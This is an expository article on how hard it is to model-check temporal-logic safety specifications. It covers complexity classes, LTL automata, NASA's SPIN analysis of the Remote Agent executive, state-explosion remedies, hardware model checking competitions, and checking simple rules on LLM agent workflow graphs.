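# How hard it is to check safety specifications written in temporal logic

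## What model checking is and how its cost is measured

Model checking uses an algorithm to decide whether a mathematical model of a system meets a formal requirement. The requirement is usually a formula of temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to propositional logic. Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into the study of concurrent programs in the 1970s, and people at first wrote the proofs by hand. In the early 1980s, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, replaced the hand proofs with programs that search the model exhaustively. When a requirement fails, such a program can often print a run of the system that violates it, which helps engineers find the fault.

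How long the search takes depends on both the logic and the type of model. For some combinations, the time grows linearly with the size of the model. For others, it grows doubly exponentially with the size of the formula, and for a few, no algorithm exists.

### The three parts of a guaranteed safe AI system

The computing resources that model checking needs matter to AI safety because one family of safety proposals relies on formal checking. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee depends on three parts. The world model mathematically describes how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification mathematically describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides evidence, ideally a proof that other people can audit, that the system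 meets the specification relative to the world model.

Their appendix formally defines a policy (the AI system's behaviour) as a map from each history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model maps a state and an action to a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The set has one member where the modeller trusts the probabilities, and several where nobody can justify a single probability, as with human behaviour. A specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or bounds that value. Model checking is one way to do this when the world model has a suitable form and the specification is a formula.

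Dalrymple and colleagues name probabilistic temporal logics and hyperproperties as candidate specification languages. One such logic is PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), which bounds the probability that a run behaves in a certain way. A hyperproperty is a condition that compares several runs, for example that two runs which differ only in secret data look identical to an outsider. Dalrymple and colleagues look beyond the reward functions common in AI research because reward functions typically cannot express such requirements.

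The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If a policy provably meets a specification over *n* steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then by the paper's calculation the specification holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This lower bound is about 37 per cent when ε is one in a thousand and there are a thousand steps. The paper notes that a more abstract model can make verification more tractable but predictions less accurate, so adding detail should lower ε but increases the computation needed for checking. For its most ambitious world models, which are formally verified abstractions of the laws of physics, the paper lists "immense computational complexity" among the main challenges.

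### A model, its runs and three requirements

The simplest world model in this field is the Kripke structure, a finite graph of states and transitions. It has one or more initial states, and each state has a label listing the basic facts true there. An example is a controller for the traffic lights where two roads cross. It starts in s₀ and, to keep the example small, has no ordinary amber phase.

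| State | Facts true in it | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | red (both roads have a red light) | s₁, s₂, s₃ |
| s₁ | g₁ (road 1 has green) | s₀, s₃ |
| s₂ | g₂ (road 2 has green) | s₀, s₃ |
| s₃ | fault (all lamps flash amber) | s₀, s₃ |

A run is an infinite sequence of states that starts in an initial state and follows the transitions, such as s₀ s₁ s₀ s₂ s₀ s₁ …. The model M satisfies a formula φ about runs, written M ⊨ φ, when every run of M satisfies φ. For now we need only two operators, G ("always") and F ("eventually"). G φ holds on a run if φ holds at every position, and F φ holds if φ holds at some position, where φ holds at a position if the part of the run starting there satisfies φ.

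The obvious invariant for a crossing is that the two roads never have green at the same time, written G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂). It holds because no label in the table contains both g₁ and g₂.

Road 1 should also get a green light infinitely often, written G F g₁. The controller does not satisfy this liveness requirement. On the run s₀ s₂ s₀ s₂ … only road 2 ever gets a green light, and on s₀ s₃ s₃ s₃ … the controller never leaves the fault state. Both counterexamples are infinite, but a tool can print each one as a finite beginning followed by a loop.

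Finally, an engineer might ask that the controller *can* always reset to red on both roads, whatever has happened so far. This is written AG EF red, where A means "on all paths from here" and E means "on some path from here". The property holds because s₀ is reachable from all four states. Schmitz (2015), in *Basics of Model Checking*, uses a two-state model of requests and acknowledgements to show the same contrast between what can happen and what must happen. An acknowledgement is reachable from every point, but one run repeats the request for ever and never reaches an acknowledgement.

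No formula about single runs can express the reset requirement. Suppose we cut the model down to the states s₀ and s₃ and the transitions s₀ → s₃ and s₃ → s₃. Its only run is also a run of the full model, so it satisfies every formula that all runs of the full model satisfy. But the reset requirement holds in the full model and fails in the smaller one, where no transition leads out of the fault. Evaluating the requirement takes the tree of possible futures, which branches wherever a state has more than one successor. Schmitz points out that one can always read the runs off the tree but generally cannot recover the tree from the runs. This difference separates linear-time logics, which describe runs, from branching-time logics, which describe trees.

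### Safety and liveness

Requirements on runs come in two basic kinds, which differ in what a checker has to search for. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a property P as a set of infinite runs. S* is the set of finite sequences of states, S^ω is the set of infinite ones, and σᵢ is the first i states of a run σ.

- P is a safety property if, for every σ in S^ω that is not in P, there is an i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β in S^ω.
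- P is a liveness property if, for every α in S*, there is a β in S^ω such that αβ is in P.

So whenever a run violates a safety property, there is a point after which no continuation can satisfy it. Examples include the invariant of the crossing and the rule that a server must handle requests in order of arrival. A liveness property, such as termination or the requirement that every request is eventually served, can still be satisfied after any finite stretch of behaviour, because the required event may happen later.

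Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "Both roads stay red until road 1 gets green" has a safety half (nothing except red comes before that green) and a liveness half (the green does come). Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P is the overlap of a safety property and a liveness property. Let P̄ be the set of runs whose every finite beginning can be extended to some run in P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L consist of the runs in P together with all runs outside P̄. The overlap of P̄ and L is then exactly P. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence α can be extended to a run in L. If some extension of α is in P, that extension is also in L. If none is, every extension of α is outside P̄ and therefore in L.

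Safety and liveness require different kinds of proof. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A liveness proof uses a well-foundedness argument, which finds a quantity that cannot decrease forever and shows that it keeps decreasing until the good thing happens. In a finite model, a safety violation is a finite path, while a liveness violation is a path into a loop in which the good thing never happens. A monitor attached to a running system can detect safety violations as they happen, but it can never detect liveness violations.

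AI researchers use "safety" more loosely. Dalrymple and colleagues say in a footnote that they mean the most important specifications of correct behaviour, not safety in the strict sense. One of their examples is a household robot that must bring people items and must not hurt anyone. Its "safety specification" includes both demands, although bringing an item at some point is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider's strict definitions of safety and liveness apply only to sets of runs. The reset requirement is not a set of runs, so it is neither safety nor liveness under those definitions. The same is true of bounds on probability and hyperproperties.

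### The complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources that any algorithm for them needs. An algorithm gives an upper bound. A lower bound is relative to a class of problems. The textbook chapter *Computational Complexity* (2016) calls a problem hard for a class C if a better algorithm for it would give better algorithms for everything in C. A problem that is both in C and C-hard is C-complete, which means its upper and lower bounds match. An upper bound without a matching lower bound may still be improved. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of primality testing, which researchers had placed in NP by the mid-1970s and three computer scientists in Kanpur showed to be in P in 2002.

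In the table, *n* is the length of the input and *p* stands for any polynomial.

| Class | What it allows | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| NL | memory proportional to log *n*, with guessing | Finding a path through a graph is the standard case, and it stays cheap on very large graphs. |
| P | time *p*(*n*) | Tools cope with large inputs as long as the power in the polynomial is small. |
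| NP | time *p*(*n*), with guessing | A computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as with a filled-in Sudoku, but no known method finds one quickly on all inputs. |
| PSPACE | memory *p*(*n*) | Memory needs can stay modest while the running time becomes exponential. |
| EXPTIME | time 2^*p*(*n*) | The hardest problems here have no polynomial algorithm, and one more variable can double the work. |
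| EXPSPACE | memory 2^*p*(*n*) | Hard inputs of moderate length exceed the memory of any computer. |
| 2EXPTIME | time 2^(2^*p*(*n*)) | With *p*(*n*) = *n*, size 5 allows about 4 billion steps, and size 9 more steps than the observable universe has atoms. |
| Non-elementary | more than any tower of exponentials of fixed height | A tool is useful only if the formulas people write stay far from the worst case. |
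| Undecidable | no algorithm at all | A tool must approximate, fail to answer on some inputs, or accept a narrower language. |

Each class from NL down to 2EXPTIME contains the one before it. Hierarchy theorems, which go back to the 1960s, prove that enough extra time or memory always makes new problems solvable. They show that NL lies strictly inside PSPACE, PSPACE strictly inside EXPSPACE, P strictly inside EXPTIME, and EXPTIME strictly inside 2EXPTIME. Non-elementary problems provably lie outside all of the classes above them in the table, and no amount of time or memory makes undecidable problems solvable. The hierarchy theorems do not prove that any two neighbouring classes from NL to 2EXPTIME differ. For instance, at least one of the steps from P to EXPTIME must be strict, but the theorems do not show which.

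Most complexity theorists conjecture that all these steps are strict. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) reports that most researchers suspect the hard problems in P versus NP, the best-known case, are truly hard, but that decades of attempts have failed to prove it. Proven separations are far weaker than the conjectures. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) shows that a multitape Turing machine running for time *t* can be simulated using only about √(*t* log *t*) memory. It follows that some explicit problems solvable in linear memory need almost quadratic time on such a machine. Williams calls this "a little progress" on P versus PSPACE, since separating the two would require showing that some problem solvable in polynomial memory needs more than any polynomial time.

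The pace may be changing. Root.cz, in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each published a machine-checkable proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP and concerns which polynomials have small arithmetic formulas or circuits. Independent mathematicians had not yet confirmed either proof, and the result would not imply P ≠ NP, which was still open then.

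For someone choosing a specification language, the difference between proved and conjectured affects how to read a lower bound. If checking a logic is EXPTIME-complete, it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. If it is PSPACE-complete, that conclusion depends on the assumption that P and PSPACE differ, which nearly everyone believes but nobody has proved.

### Three sizes to measure against

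A term like "exponential time" means little unless we say what the time is exponential in. The input to model checking consists of a model and a specification, and the model can come in two forms.

The size of an explicit model is the number of its states plus the number of its transitions, so the crossing has size 4 + 9 = 13. The size of a formula is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, so G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂) has size 5. Combined complexity is the complexity of model checking when both the model and the formula count as input. Model complexity, which Schmitz calls data complexity, is the complexity when the formula is fixed and only the model grows.

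Combined complexity and model complexity can differ greatly. For linear temporal logic, a standard algorithm takes time proportional to |M| × 2^|φ|. That is 13 × 32 = 416 for the invariant of the crossing, and more than 14 trillion for a formula of 40 nodes on the same four states. With φ fixed, the bound is linear in the size of the model. The difference is even greater for first-order logic over runs, where formulas mention time points by name ("there is a time x after y such that …"). Schmitz lists its combined complexity as non-elementary. Yet any single formula can be translated into an automaton once, and the model can then be searched in time linear in its size. The tower of exponentials remains in the constant factor, which model complexity does not include.

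Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (2002), in *A Parametric Analysis of the State Explosion Problem in Model Checking*, argue that the difficulty in practice comes from the model, which is huge, while the formula is small. Engineers almost never write the model out state by state. They write a program, a circuit or a set of communicating components, and the graph is generated from that description. The length of the description is the third measure.

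If twenty crossings each have their own copy of the controller, their descriptions have a total size of only 20 × 13 = 260, but the combined system has 4²⁰ states, or about 1.1 trillion. This growth is called state explosion. Demri and colleagues note that, for all the main model-checking problems and the usual ways of combining components, studies had found the problem exponentially harder when the model is given implicitly as a set of components. Even checking whether some state is reachable, the simplest problem, goes from NL on an explicit graph to PSPACE-complete on a product of components.

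The proof of that hardness encodes a Turing machine restricted to *k* squares of tape as a product of small components. Each square has a component that holds its symbol, and two more components hold the machine's control state and the position of its head. All *k* + 2 components move together on shared labels of the form "rule *t* fires with the head at square *i*", so the product mimics the Turing machine step by step and can reach a certain state exactly when the machine accepts. Since *k* + 2 small components can encode any computation that fits into *k* squares of memory, a general reachability checker must be able to decide the outcome of every such computation.

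A model checker can search exponentially many states without using exponential memory. It can guess a path one step at a time and store only the current state of each component and a step counter. For a broad class of compact descriptions, *Complexity Results for Model Checking* gives polynomial-memory bounds for both linear-time and branching-time logics, whereas the classic algorithms would need memory exponential in the size of the description. Saving memory this way takes more time, because a search that doesn't record the states it has visited will repeat much of its work.

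Keeping the number of components fixed does not help much either. For *k* components with total size *n*, the product can be searched in time of about *n*ᵏ, which is polynomial for each *k* but has an exponent that grows with *k*. At *n* = 100 and *k* = 10, *n*ᵏ is 10²⁰. A better bound would have the form f(*k*) × *n*ᶜ with the same *c* for all *k*, so that *k* affects only a constant factor. Demri and colleagues show that algorithms with such a bound very probably do not exist for any of the problems they study, from reachability to temporal logic model checking.

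Some compact descriptions are easier to check. In a hierarchical state machine, a node can stand for another machine. In a clock, for example, every node of the hours machine can call the same minutes machine. A clock that counts the seconds in a day has 86,400 states when flattened, but three nested machines for hours, minutes and seconds need only about 150 nodes. *Model Checking of Hierarchical State Machines* gives algorithms that check linear-time requirements in time polynomial in the size of the hierarchical machine, without flattening it. The checker can reuse its results for a submachine, whereas components running in parallel can interleave in ways that leave nothing to reuse.

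### Worst-case bounds and actual running times

A complexity class describes how the time or memory needed for the worst input of each size grows as inputs get longer, not how many seconds a particular check takes. Reachability is among the easiest problems by this measure, but the twenty crossings still have 1.1 trillion states. A tool that visited ten million states per second would take about thirty hours, and storing them at five bytes each would take 5.5 terabytes. With five more crossings, the same linear-time search would take three and a half years.

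A hardness proof guarantees only that some inputs are hard, and those inputs usually encode Turing machines, which real traffic-light controllers are not designed to do. If the twenty crossings are independent, we can show that none of them ever gives green to both roads by checking each controller separately, which takes twenty searches of a graph of size 13 and avoids building the product. Separate checks are no longer enough if the controllers coordinate, say to give a driver a run of green lights along the main road, and a requirement mentions several crossings at once. The checker must then exploit some other structure or search the product. The complexity class is the same whether the crossings are independent or coordinated.

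## Checking NASA's Remote Agent with linear temporal logic

For about a day in May 1999, an artificial intelligence program called Remote Agent controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. Its planner turned mission goals into schedules, its executive carried them out by commanding the spacecraft's systems, and a third component, Livingstone, diagnosed failures and suggested recoveries. Two years earlier, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had checked a piece of the executive with SPIN, a model checker for concurrent programs. Havelund, Lowry and Penix (2001) describe that check in the journal article *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN*. A companion paper by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, also covers what went wrong in space.

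### The lock table and its daemon

The executive runs many tasks at once, and these can conflict, as when one needs the camera on and another needs it off. A task must therefore lock a property such as "camera on" in a shared lock table before making it true. A separate database records which properties hold on board. If a property that a task has locked and achieved stops holding, it counts as broken, and the executive must interrupt every task that depends on it. A background process called the daemon does this. It compares the lock table with the database whenever either changes, and sleeps otherwise.

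This is ordinary operating-system code. The check left out the planning and diagnosis that made Remote Agent an AI system.

Havelund and colleagues rewrote about 3,000 lines of LISP by hand as 500 lines of PROMELA, SPIN's input language, which describes processes that run in parallel and share variables or exchange messages. PROMELA has no floating-point numbers and no clock, according to course slides from the University of Oslo, so it suits questions about the order of events, not their timing. The model had only a few tasks and properties, which kept the number of states small. They chose what to leave out by judgement and did not prove that the model kept every error in the LISP code, so they may have missed some. But every error they found in the model was also in the LISP code.

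They stated two requirements. The release property says that a task releases all its locks before it terminates, and an assertion at the end of each task was enough to check it. The abort property says that if a locked property breaks, all tasks relying on it will be terminated. That is a liveness property, so the researchers wrote it in LTL (linear temporal logic):

G (broken → F informed)

SPIN's own notation has [] for G and <> for F.

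### Syntax and semantics of LTL

LTL builds its formulas from basic facts *p* with two Boolean and two temporal operators, X ("next") and U ("until"):

φ ::= *p* | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Let σ = s₀ s₁ s₂ … be a run. We write σ, i ⊨ φ when φ holds at position i of σ.

- σ, i ⊨ *p* if *p* is in the label of sᵢ.
- σ, i ⊨ ¬φ if σ, i ⊨ φ does not hold.
- σ, i ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if both σ, i ⊨ φ and σ, i ⊨ ψ.
- σ, i ⊨ X φ if σ, i+1 ⊨ φ.
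- σ, i ⊨ φ U ψ if there is a j ≥ i with σ, j ⊨ ψ, and σ, k ⊨ φ for every k with i ≤ k < j.

The other operators are abbreviations. F φ stands for true U φ, G φ for ¬F ¬φ, and φ → ψ for ¬(φ ∧ ¬ψ). The formula red U g₁ means that both roads at the crossing stay red until road 1 gets green. A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0.

### Searching for a run that breaks the rule

A model usually has infinitely many runs, so no algorithm can test them one by one. In 1986 Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper showed how to turn the problem into a search of a finite graph. A much smaller version of NASA's daemon is enough to show how their algorithm works. In this version, something on board may break a property at almost any moment.

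| State | What the daemon is doing | Facts true in it | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₀ | checking the lock table | none | d₁, d₃ |
| d₁ | has seen no new events, is about to sleep | none | d₂, d₄ |
| d₂ | sleeping | none | d₂, d₃ |
| d₃ | checking the lock table | broken | d₆ |
| d₄ | is about to sleep | broken | d₅ |
| d₅ | sleeping | broken | d₅, d₃ |
| d₆ | terminating the affected tasks | informed | d₀ |

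The first step is to negate the formula G (broken → F informed), which gives F (broken ∧ G ¬informed). This describes exactly the bad runs, in which a property breaks at some point and the tasks are never informed from then on.

The second step builds a Büchi automaton for the negation. A Büchi automaton is a finite automaton that reads infinite runs and accepts a run if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. This one has two states, q₀ and q₁, and only q₁ is accepting. It starts in q₀ and may stay there whatever it reads. When it reads a state in the run where "broken" is true and "informed" is false, it may also move to q₁. It can stay in q₁ only as long as "informed" remains false. If "informed" becomes true, the automaton has no move left and that attempt to accept the run fails.

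In the third step we form the product of the model and the automaton. Its nodes are pairs such as (d₀, q₀), and an edge goes from (d, q) to (d′, q′) if the model can go from d to d′ and the automaton can go from q to q′ while reading the label of d. Of the 7 × 2 = 14 pairs, 10 are reachable from (d₀, q₀).

The last step searches for an accepting cycle, meaning a reachable loop that passes through an accepting automaton state. The product has one:

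(d₀, q₀) → (d₁, q₀) → (d₄, q₀) → (d₅, q₁) → (d₅, q₁) → …

Dropping the automaton states leaves the counterexample d₀ d₁ d₄ d₅ d₅ …. The daemon detects no new events and is about to sleep. Before it does, a property breaks and a signal is sent, but nothing is waiting for it yet. The daemon then sleeps and may never wake. SPIN found the same error in the NASA model. Havelund and colleagues proposed putting the test and the call to sleep into a critical section, a stretch of code that other processes cannot interrupt. In the table, that deletes the transition from d₁ to d₄. States d₄ and d₅ are then unreachable, so the product has no accepting cycle and the property holds.

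SPIN finds accepting cycles with two depth-first searches, one nested in the other. Whenever the outer search backtracks from an accepting pair, the inner one looks for a path back to that pair. The inner searches share a record of the pairs they have visited, so neither search visits any pair twice and the total time is linear in the size of the product. SPIN also generates pairs only as it reaches them, so it can report an error without building the rest of the graph.

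### Five errors in 1997 and a deadlock in 1999

The searches explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, using 2 to 7 megabytes of memory and at most 20 seconds. They found five errors. Three violated the abort property, one violated the release property, and one merely made some code run twice. In the release error, the daemon could interrupt a task just before the task released a lock, and the task then ended with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected all the code except the release itself against such interruptions. They told the researchers that testing would probably not have found these errors.

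Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. The next morning, SpaceDaily reported, it failed to shut down the ion engine when it should have. Two threads in the executive were each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. One of them had missed an event that arrived after it checked an event counter but before it went to sleep. This was the same error as the daemon's, in a different part of the program. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had never triggered it, and a member of the team told the reporter John McHale that they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth. The flight team found the cause within the day, and Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives that Friday. The team also wrote a patch, but the mission went without it because it hadn't been tested enough and the fault was unlikely to recur.

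The 1997 check could not have caught this deadlock, because programmers wrote the faulty code after the check had ended. The Ames researchers spent the weekend after the failure testing whether their tools would have caught it, without being told where the fault was. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines by reading the code, and a second group modelled them in Java. The group's own translator, Java PathFinder, turned the model into PROMELA, and SPIN found the deadlock. The abstraction took about two hours, which is good evidence that a model checker can confirm a suspicion quickly. The exercise is weaker evidence that the tools would have found the error unprompted, because the researchers knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997.

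The event counter in the real program can grow without limit, which would make the state space infinite, so the researchers counted modulo 3 in their model. Three events in quick succession then look the same as none, so a model checker could report an error that the real program does not have. The researchers later built a tool that replaces the counters with a Boolean variable for whether two counts are equal. The tool uses an automatic prover to ensure that the simplified program can still do everything the original can.

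### How the running time grows

For an arbitrary formula, the automaton has to keep track of which subformulas must hold from the current position on. The key is the identity

φ U ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X (φ U ψ)),

which splits an "until" into something to check now and something to pass on to the next position. Each automaton state is a set of subformulas, and a formula of size |φ| has at most |φ| of them, so there are at most 2^|φ| sets. The acceptance condition must also rule out runs that pass an "until" on for ever without reaching its ψ. Encoding that in a single set of accepting states multiplies the number of states by at most about |φ|. The automaton therefore has 2^O(|φ|) states, and searching its product with the model takes time

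|M| × 2^O(|φ|).

Orna Lichtenstein and Amir Pnueli had proved this bound in 1985 by a different construction, without Büchi automata.

In the same year, Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved that LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete in combined complexity. It is in PSPACE because the guessing search used for products of components can also look for an accepting cycle without writing down the automaton. Besides some bookkeeping, the search stores only the current pair of model state and automaton state and the pair to which the cycle must return. A model state takes about log₂ |M| bits and an automaton state about one bit per subformula. Savitch's theorem then removes the guessing but squares the memory needed.

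The hardness proof encodes a Turing machine with *n* squares of tape in a formula ψ. It represents a computation as a row of symbols, with *n* symbols for each configuration of the machine, so the same square recurs every *n* positions. The model is a graph in which any symbol can follow any other, so its runs are all possible rows. A run satisfies ψ if it begins with the right input, each symbol follows correctly from the symbols around the same square in the previous configuration, and the machine eventually accepts. Looking ahead by one configuration takes *n* copies of X, so the length of ψ grows only in proportion to *n*. The machine accepts exactly when some run satisfies ψ, that is, when the model does not satisfy ¬ψ.

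If the formula is fixed, the automaton has constant size. The guessing algorithm then needs only enough memory for a few model states, which is logarithmic in |M|, so the model complexity of LTL is in NL. NL is closed under complement, so checking that no accepting cycle exists is also in NL. The problem is NL-complete because reachability is a special case of it.

### Are formulas short enough to ignore?

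The standard defence of the exponential factor is that people write short formulas about large models, and the Remote Agent case fits this well. The abort property has five nodes and its automaton has two states, so the product is at most twice the size of the model. A long list of requirements isn't a problem either, because a tool can check each one separately, so the checking times add up instead of multiplying.

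But a formula's automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. Suppose a spacecraft has *n* alarms and the requirement is that they never all go off in the same run, written ¬(F a₁ ∧ … ∧ F aₙ). An automaton for the bad runs must keep track of which alarms have already gone off, and it provably needs 2ⁿ states. That is 1,024 states for ten alarms and more than a billion for thirty. Splitting the requirement does not help here, because the alarm that stays silent may differ from run to run. Sistla and Clarke's proof is a more extreme case, since its model depends only on the machine's alphabet and the formula encodes the whole computation.

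Assumptions about the environment also make formulas longer. In the small model of the daemon, a later event would wake it from d₅, so an engineer who believes that events keep coming might add that as a premise. The automaton would then be larger, and the check would pass despite the error, because the run that stays in d₅ for ever would no longer count as a violation. Restricted forms of LTL avoid some of the extra computation by ruling out the combinations of operators that require the most work to check.

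Results from the Model Checking Contest, in which tools analyse Petri nets (compact descriptions of concurrent systems as tokens moving between places), suggest that the formula is seldom what limits a tool. Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues (2026), in *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026*, report that Tapaal answered more questions than any other tool in both LTL and CTL (computation tree logic), the main branching-time logic. In theory, CTL is faster to check on explicit models, because the time grows only linearly with the formula. Yet of the 62,496 formulas in each logic, Tapaal answered 58,135 in LTL (93 per cent) and 46,079 in CTL (74 per cent). The LTL and CTL formulas were different, so this does not show that LTL is easier, but it is evidence against the idea that LTL's exponential factor determines what tools can handle.

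So the standard defence is a sound rule of thumb for requirements like the abort property, and a designer can usually spot the exceptions. Most of the effort in the Remote Agent check went into building the model, rather than into dealing with the formula or the number of states. Building the model took about twelve person-weeks. The checking, including the work on the properties, took about a week at most, as Pecheur also reports in *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*.

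### Forty components

The NASA models stayed below 200,000 states because people had reduced them. Without such reductions, forty components with four states each have 4⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁰ combined states, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. A search that visited ten million states per second would take 3.8 billion years. Even checking an invariant has this problem, because it is a reachability problem, which is PSPACE-complete when the system is described as a list of components.

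Model checking full LTL on compact descriptions is also PSPACE-complete, because the guessing algorithm needs only two bits for each of the forty components, or 80 bits for a state, and at most about one bit for each subformula. A formula would need about 80 subformulas, each adding close to a full bit, to add as much to the search as the forty components do.

### Ways around state explosion

SPIN used partial-order reduction on Remote Agent to avoid exploring every order of steps that do not affect each other. If each of forty processes has one independent step to take, the steps can happen in 40! orders and pass through 2⁴⁰ states, about 1.1 trillion. All orders end in the same state, so it is enough to explore one, which passes through 41 states. The reduction is valid only if the property has the same truth value for every order, which generally excludes formulas with X. It must also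 keep both orders of any two steps whose order matters. In the daemon, a signal sent before the process sleeps is lost, while a signal sent afterward wakes it, so the reduction keeps both orders and SPIN still finds the error.

SPIN can also save memory with bitstate hashing, which stores only a few bits for each visited state instead of the state itself. Two different states can have the same bits, in which case the search skips one of them and may miss an error.

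**Symbolic model checking** works with sets of states. The formula "component 7 is in state 2" describes 4³⁹ states of the forty components. Starting from the initial states, the tool repeatedly adds every state reachable in one more step until the set stops growing. Early symbolic tools stored the sets as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that represent Boolean functions. These diagrams can be small even for very large sets, but for some systems they grow exponentially, and their size often depends on the order of the variables.

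**Bounded model checking** hands the problem to a SAT solver, a program that looks for an assignment of truth values satisfying a Boolean formula. If I describes the initial states, T the transitions and B the bad states, then

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ))

is satisfiable exactly when some bad state is reachable within *k* steps. For the forty components and *k* = 50, the states take only 51 × 80 = 4,080 Boolean variables. The method is good at finding errors, but if the solver finds none, one may still lie at step 51.

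**IC3**, which Aaron Bradley introduced in 2011, also uses a SAT solver but can prove that a property holds. It keeps a series of sets F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ, where Fᵢ contains at least all the states reachable within i steps. When the solver finds a state in Fₖ that can lead to a bad one, IC3 checks whether any state in Fₖ₋₁ leads to that state. If none does, IC3 removes the state from Fₖ, along with as many similar states as the same argument rules out. If one does, IC3 repeats the check on that predecessor, one set further back. A chain of predecessors that reaches an initial state is a counterexample. If two neighbouring sets become equal, that set is an invariant that excludes all bad states, so the property holds.

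IC3 only decides reachability, but a standard trick extends it to liveness. The tool adds a second copy of the state variables to the model. At some point along the run, it saves the current state in that copy and then records whether an accepting automaton state occurs. A later state is "bad" if it equals the saved state and an accepting state has occurred since the save, because the run has then closed an accepting cycle. This doubles the number of state variables, to about 160 for the forty components.

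Hardware designers rely on these methods, and the Hardware Model Checking Competition tests how well they work. In the October 2025 competition, each tool had one hour, 16 processor cores and 120 gigabytes of memory per problem (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025, *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)*). rIC3, which is primarily based on IC3 (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker*), won on safety properties of circuits. It solved 274 of 330 problems, with 99 counterexamples and 175 proofs. On liveness properties, the tool nuXmv solved 220 of 264. Each tool solved 83 per cent of its problems, though the liveness problems date from 2017 and nuXmv had no official rival. The organisers had removed problems that every entrant solved within ten seconds, so the typical circuit is probably easier to check than these figures suggest.

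In the main safety track, a claim that a property holds counted only if it came with a certificate, here a circuit with an invariant that a separate program could check. The guaranteed safe AI proposal calls for this kind of evidence, since nobody has to trust the tool that produced it. Biere, Froleyks and Preiner (2025) note in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* that rIC3 had beaten the best older tool the previous year, even though rIC3 had to produce certificates and the older tool did not. In 2025 the checker rejected nine of 992 certificates for proofs. Validating all the answers on circuits took 33 hours, while finding them took 900 hours.

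The tools did worse on designs with arrays, which represent memories. The best tool, Pono, solved 165 of 310 problems. Across the two tracks where designs are described using whole numbers and arrays instead of single bits, 171 of 640 problems were not solved by any entrant.

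## Cheap fragments of linear temporal logic in LLM agent workflows

Agents built on large language models (LLMs) can often be modeled with far fewer states than those circuits. Many developers lay out an agent's work as a graph whose nodes are steps, such as calls to the LLM or to a tool, and whose edges are permitted transitions. The safety rules also tend to be short. A typical rule is that a customer-service agent must not access customer data before authentication.

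In LTL the rule is ¬access W auth, where W means "weak until". The formula φ W ψ abbreviates G φ ∨ (φ U ψ), so ψ need never happen as long as φ keeps holding.

### A login rule on a five-node workflow

An automaton for this rule needs three states. It starts in q₀ and stays there until it reads "auth", which moves it to q₁, or "access", which moves it to q₂. It never leaves q₁, where the customer has logged in, or q₂, where the agent has broken the rule. The agent can't break the rule once the automaton reaches q₁, so a checker can drop that state and use only two.

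Suppose the agent has this workflow:

| Node | Step | Event | Possible next nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ | the LLM reads the request and picks a route | none | w₁, w₂ |
| w₁ | a tool checks the customer's identity | auth | w₃ |
| w₂ | the LLM answers a general question | none | w₃, w₄ |
| w₃ | a tool fetches the customer's record | access | w₄ |
| w₄ | the agent sends its reply | none | none (end) |

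The checker searches pairs of a node and an automaton state, as in the product construction for the Remote Agent daemon. Because the rule is a safety property, the checker only has to look for a path into q₂ and can ignore cycles. It finds (w₀, q₀) → (w₂, q₀) → (w₃, q₀), and the event at w₃ then leads to q₂. On this path, the agent starts on a general question, decides it needs the customer's record, and fetches it without a login. If the developer replaces the edge w₂ → w₃ with w₂ → w₁, only six pairs are reachable and none leads to q₂.

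The search covers every route the LLM could pick, including routes it would never pick in practice. The search can therefore raise false alarms, but it misses no violation as long as the running program follows the graph and the events are labelled correctly. It cannot show whether the identity check at w₁ works well.

### Agentproof and AgentVerify

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of check for the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. It extracts the graph from the program, so nobody has to build a model by hand, which took most of the effort in the Remote Agent check. Users write rules in a small language with seven forms. "Never a" gives an automaton with two states, "a until b" gives three, and "b within k steps of a" gives k + 2. Joining two rules with "and" or "or" multiplies their numbers of states.

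The language has no form for ¬access W auth, because it allows "until" only between plain events, without negation. A separate check covers the same pattern for human approval by deleting all approval nodes from the graph and testing whether a sensitive tool is still reachable. The same method works for the login rule. With w₁ deleted, the search still reaches w₃ in the faulty workflow but not in the repaired one.

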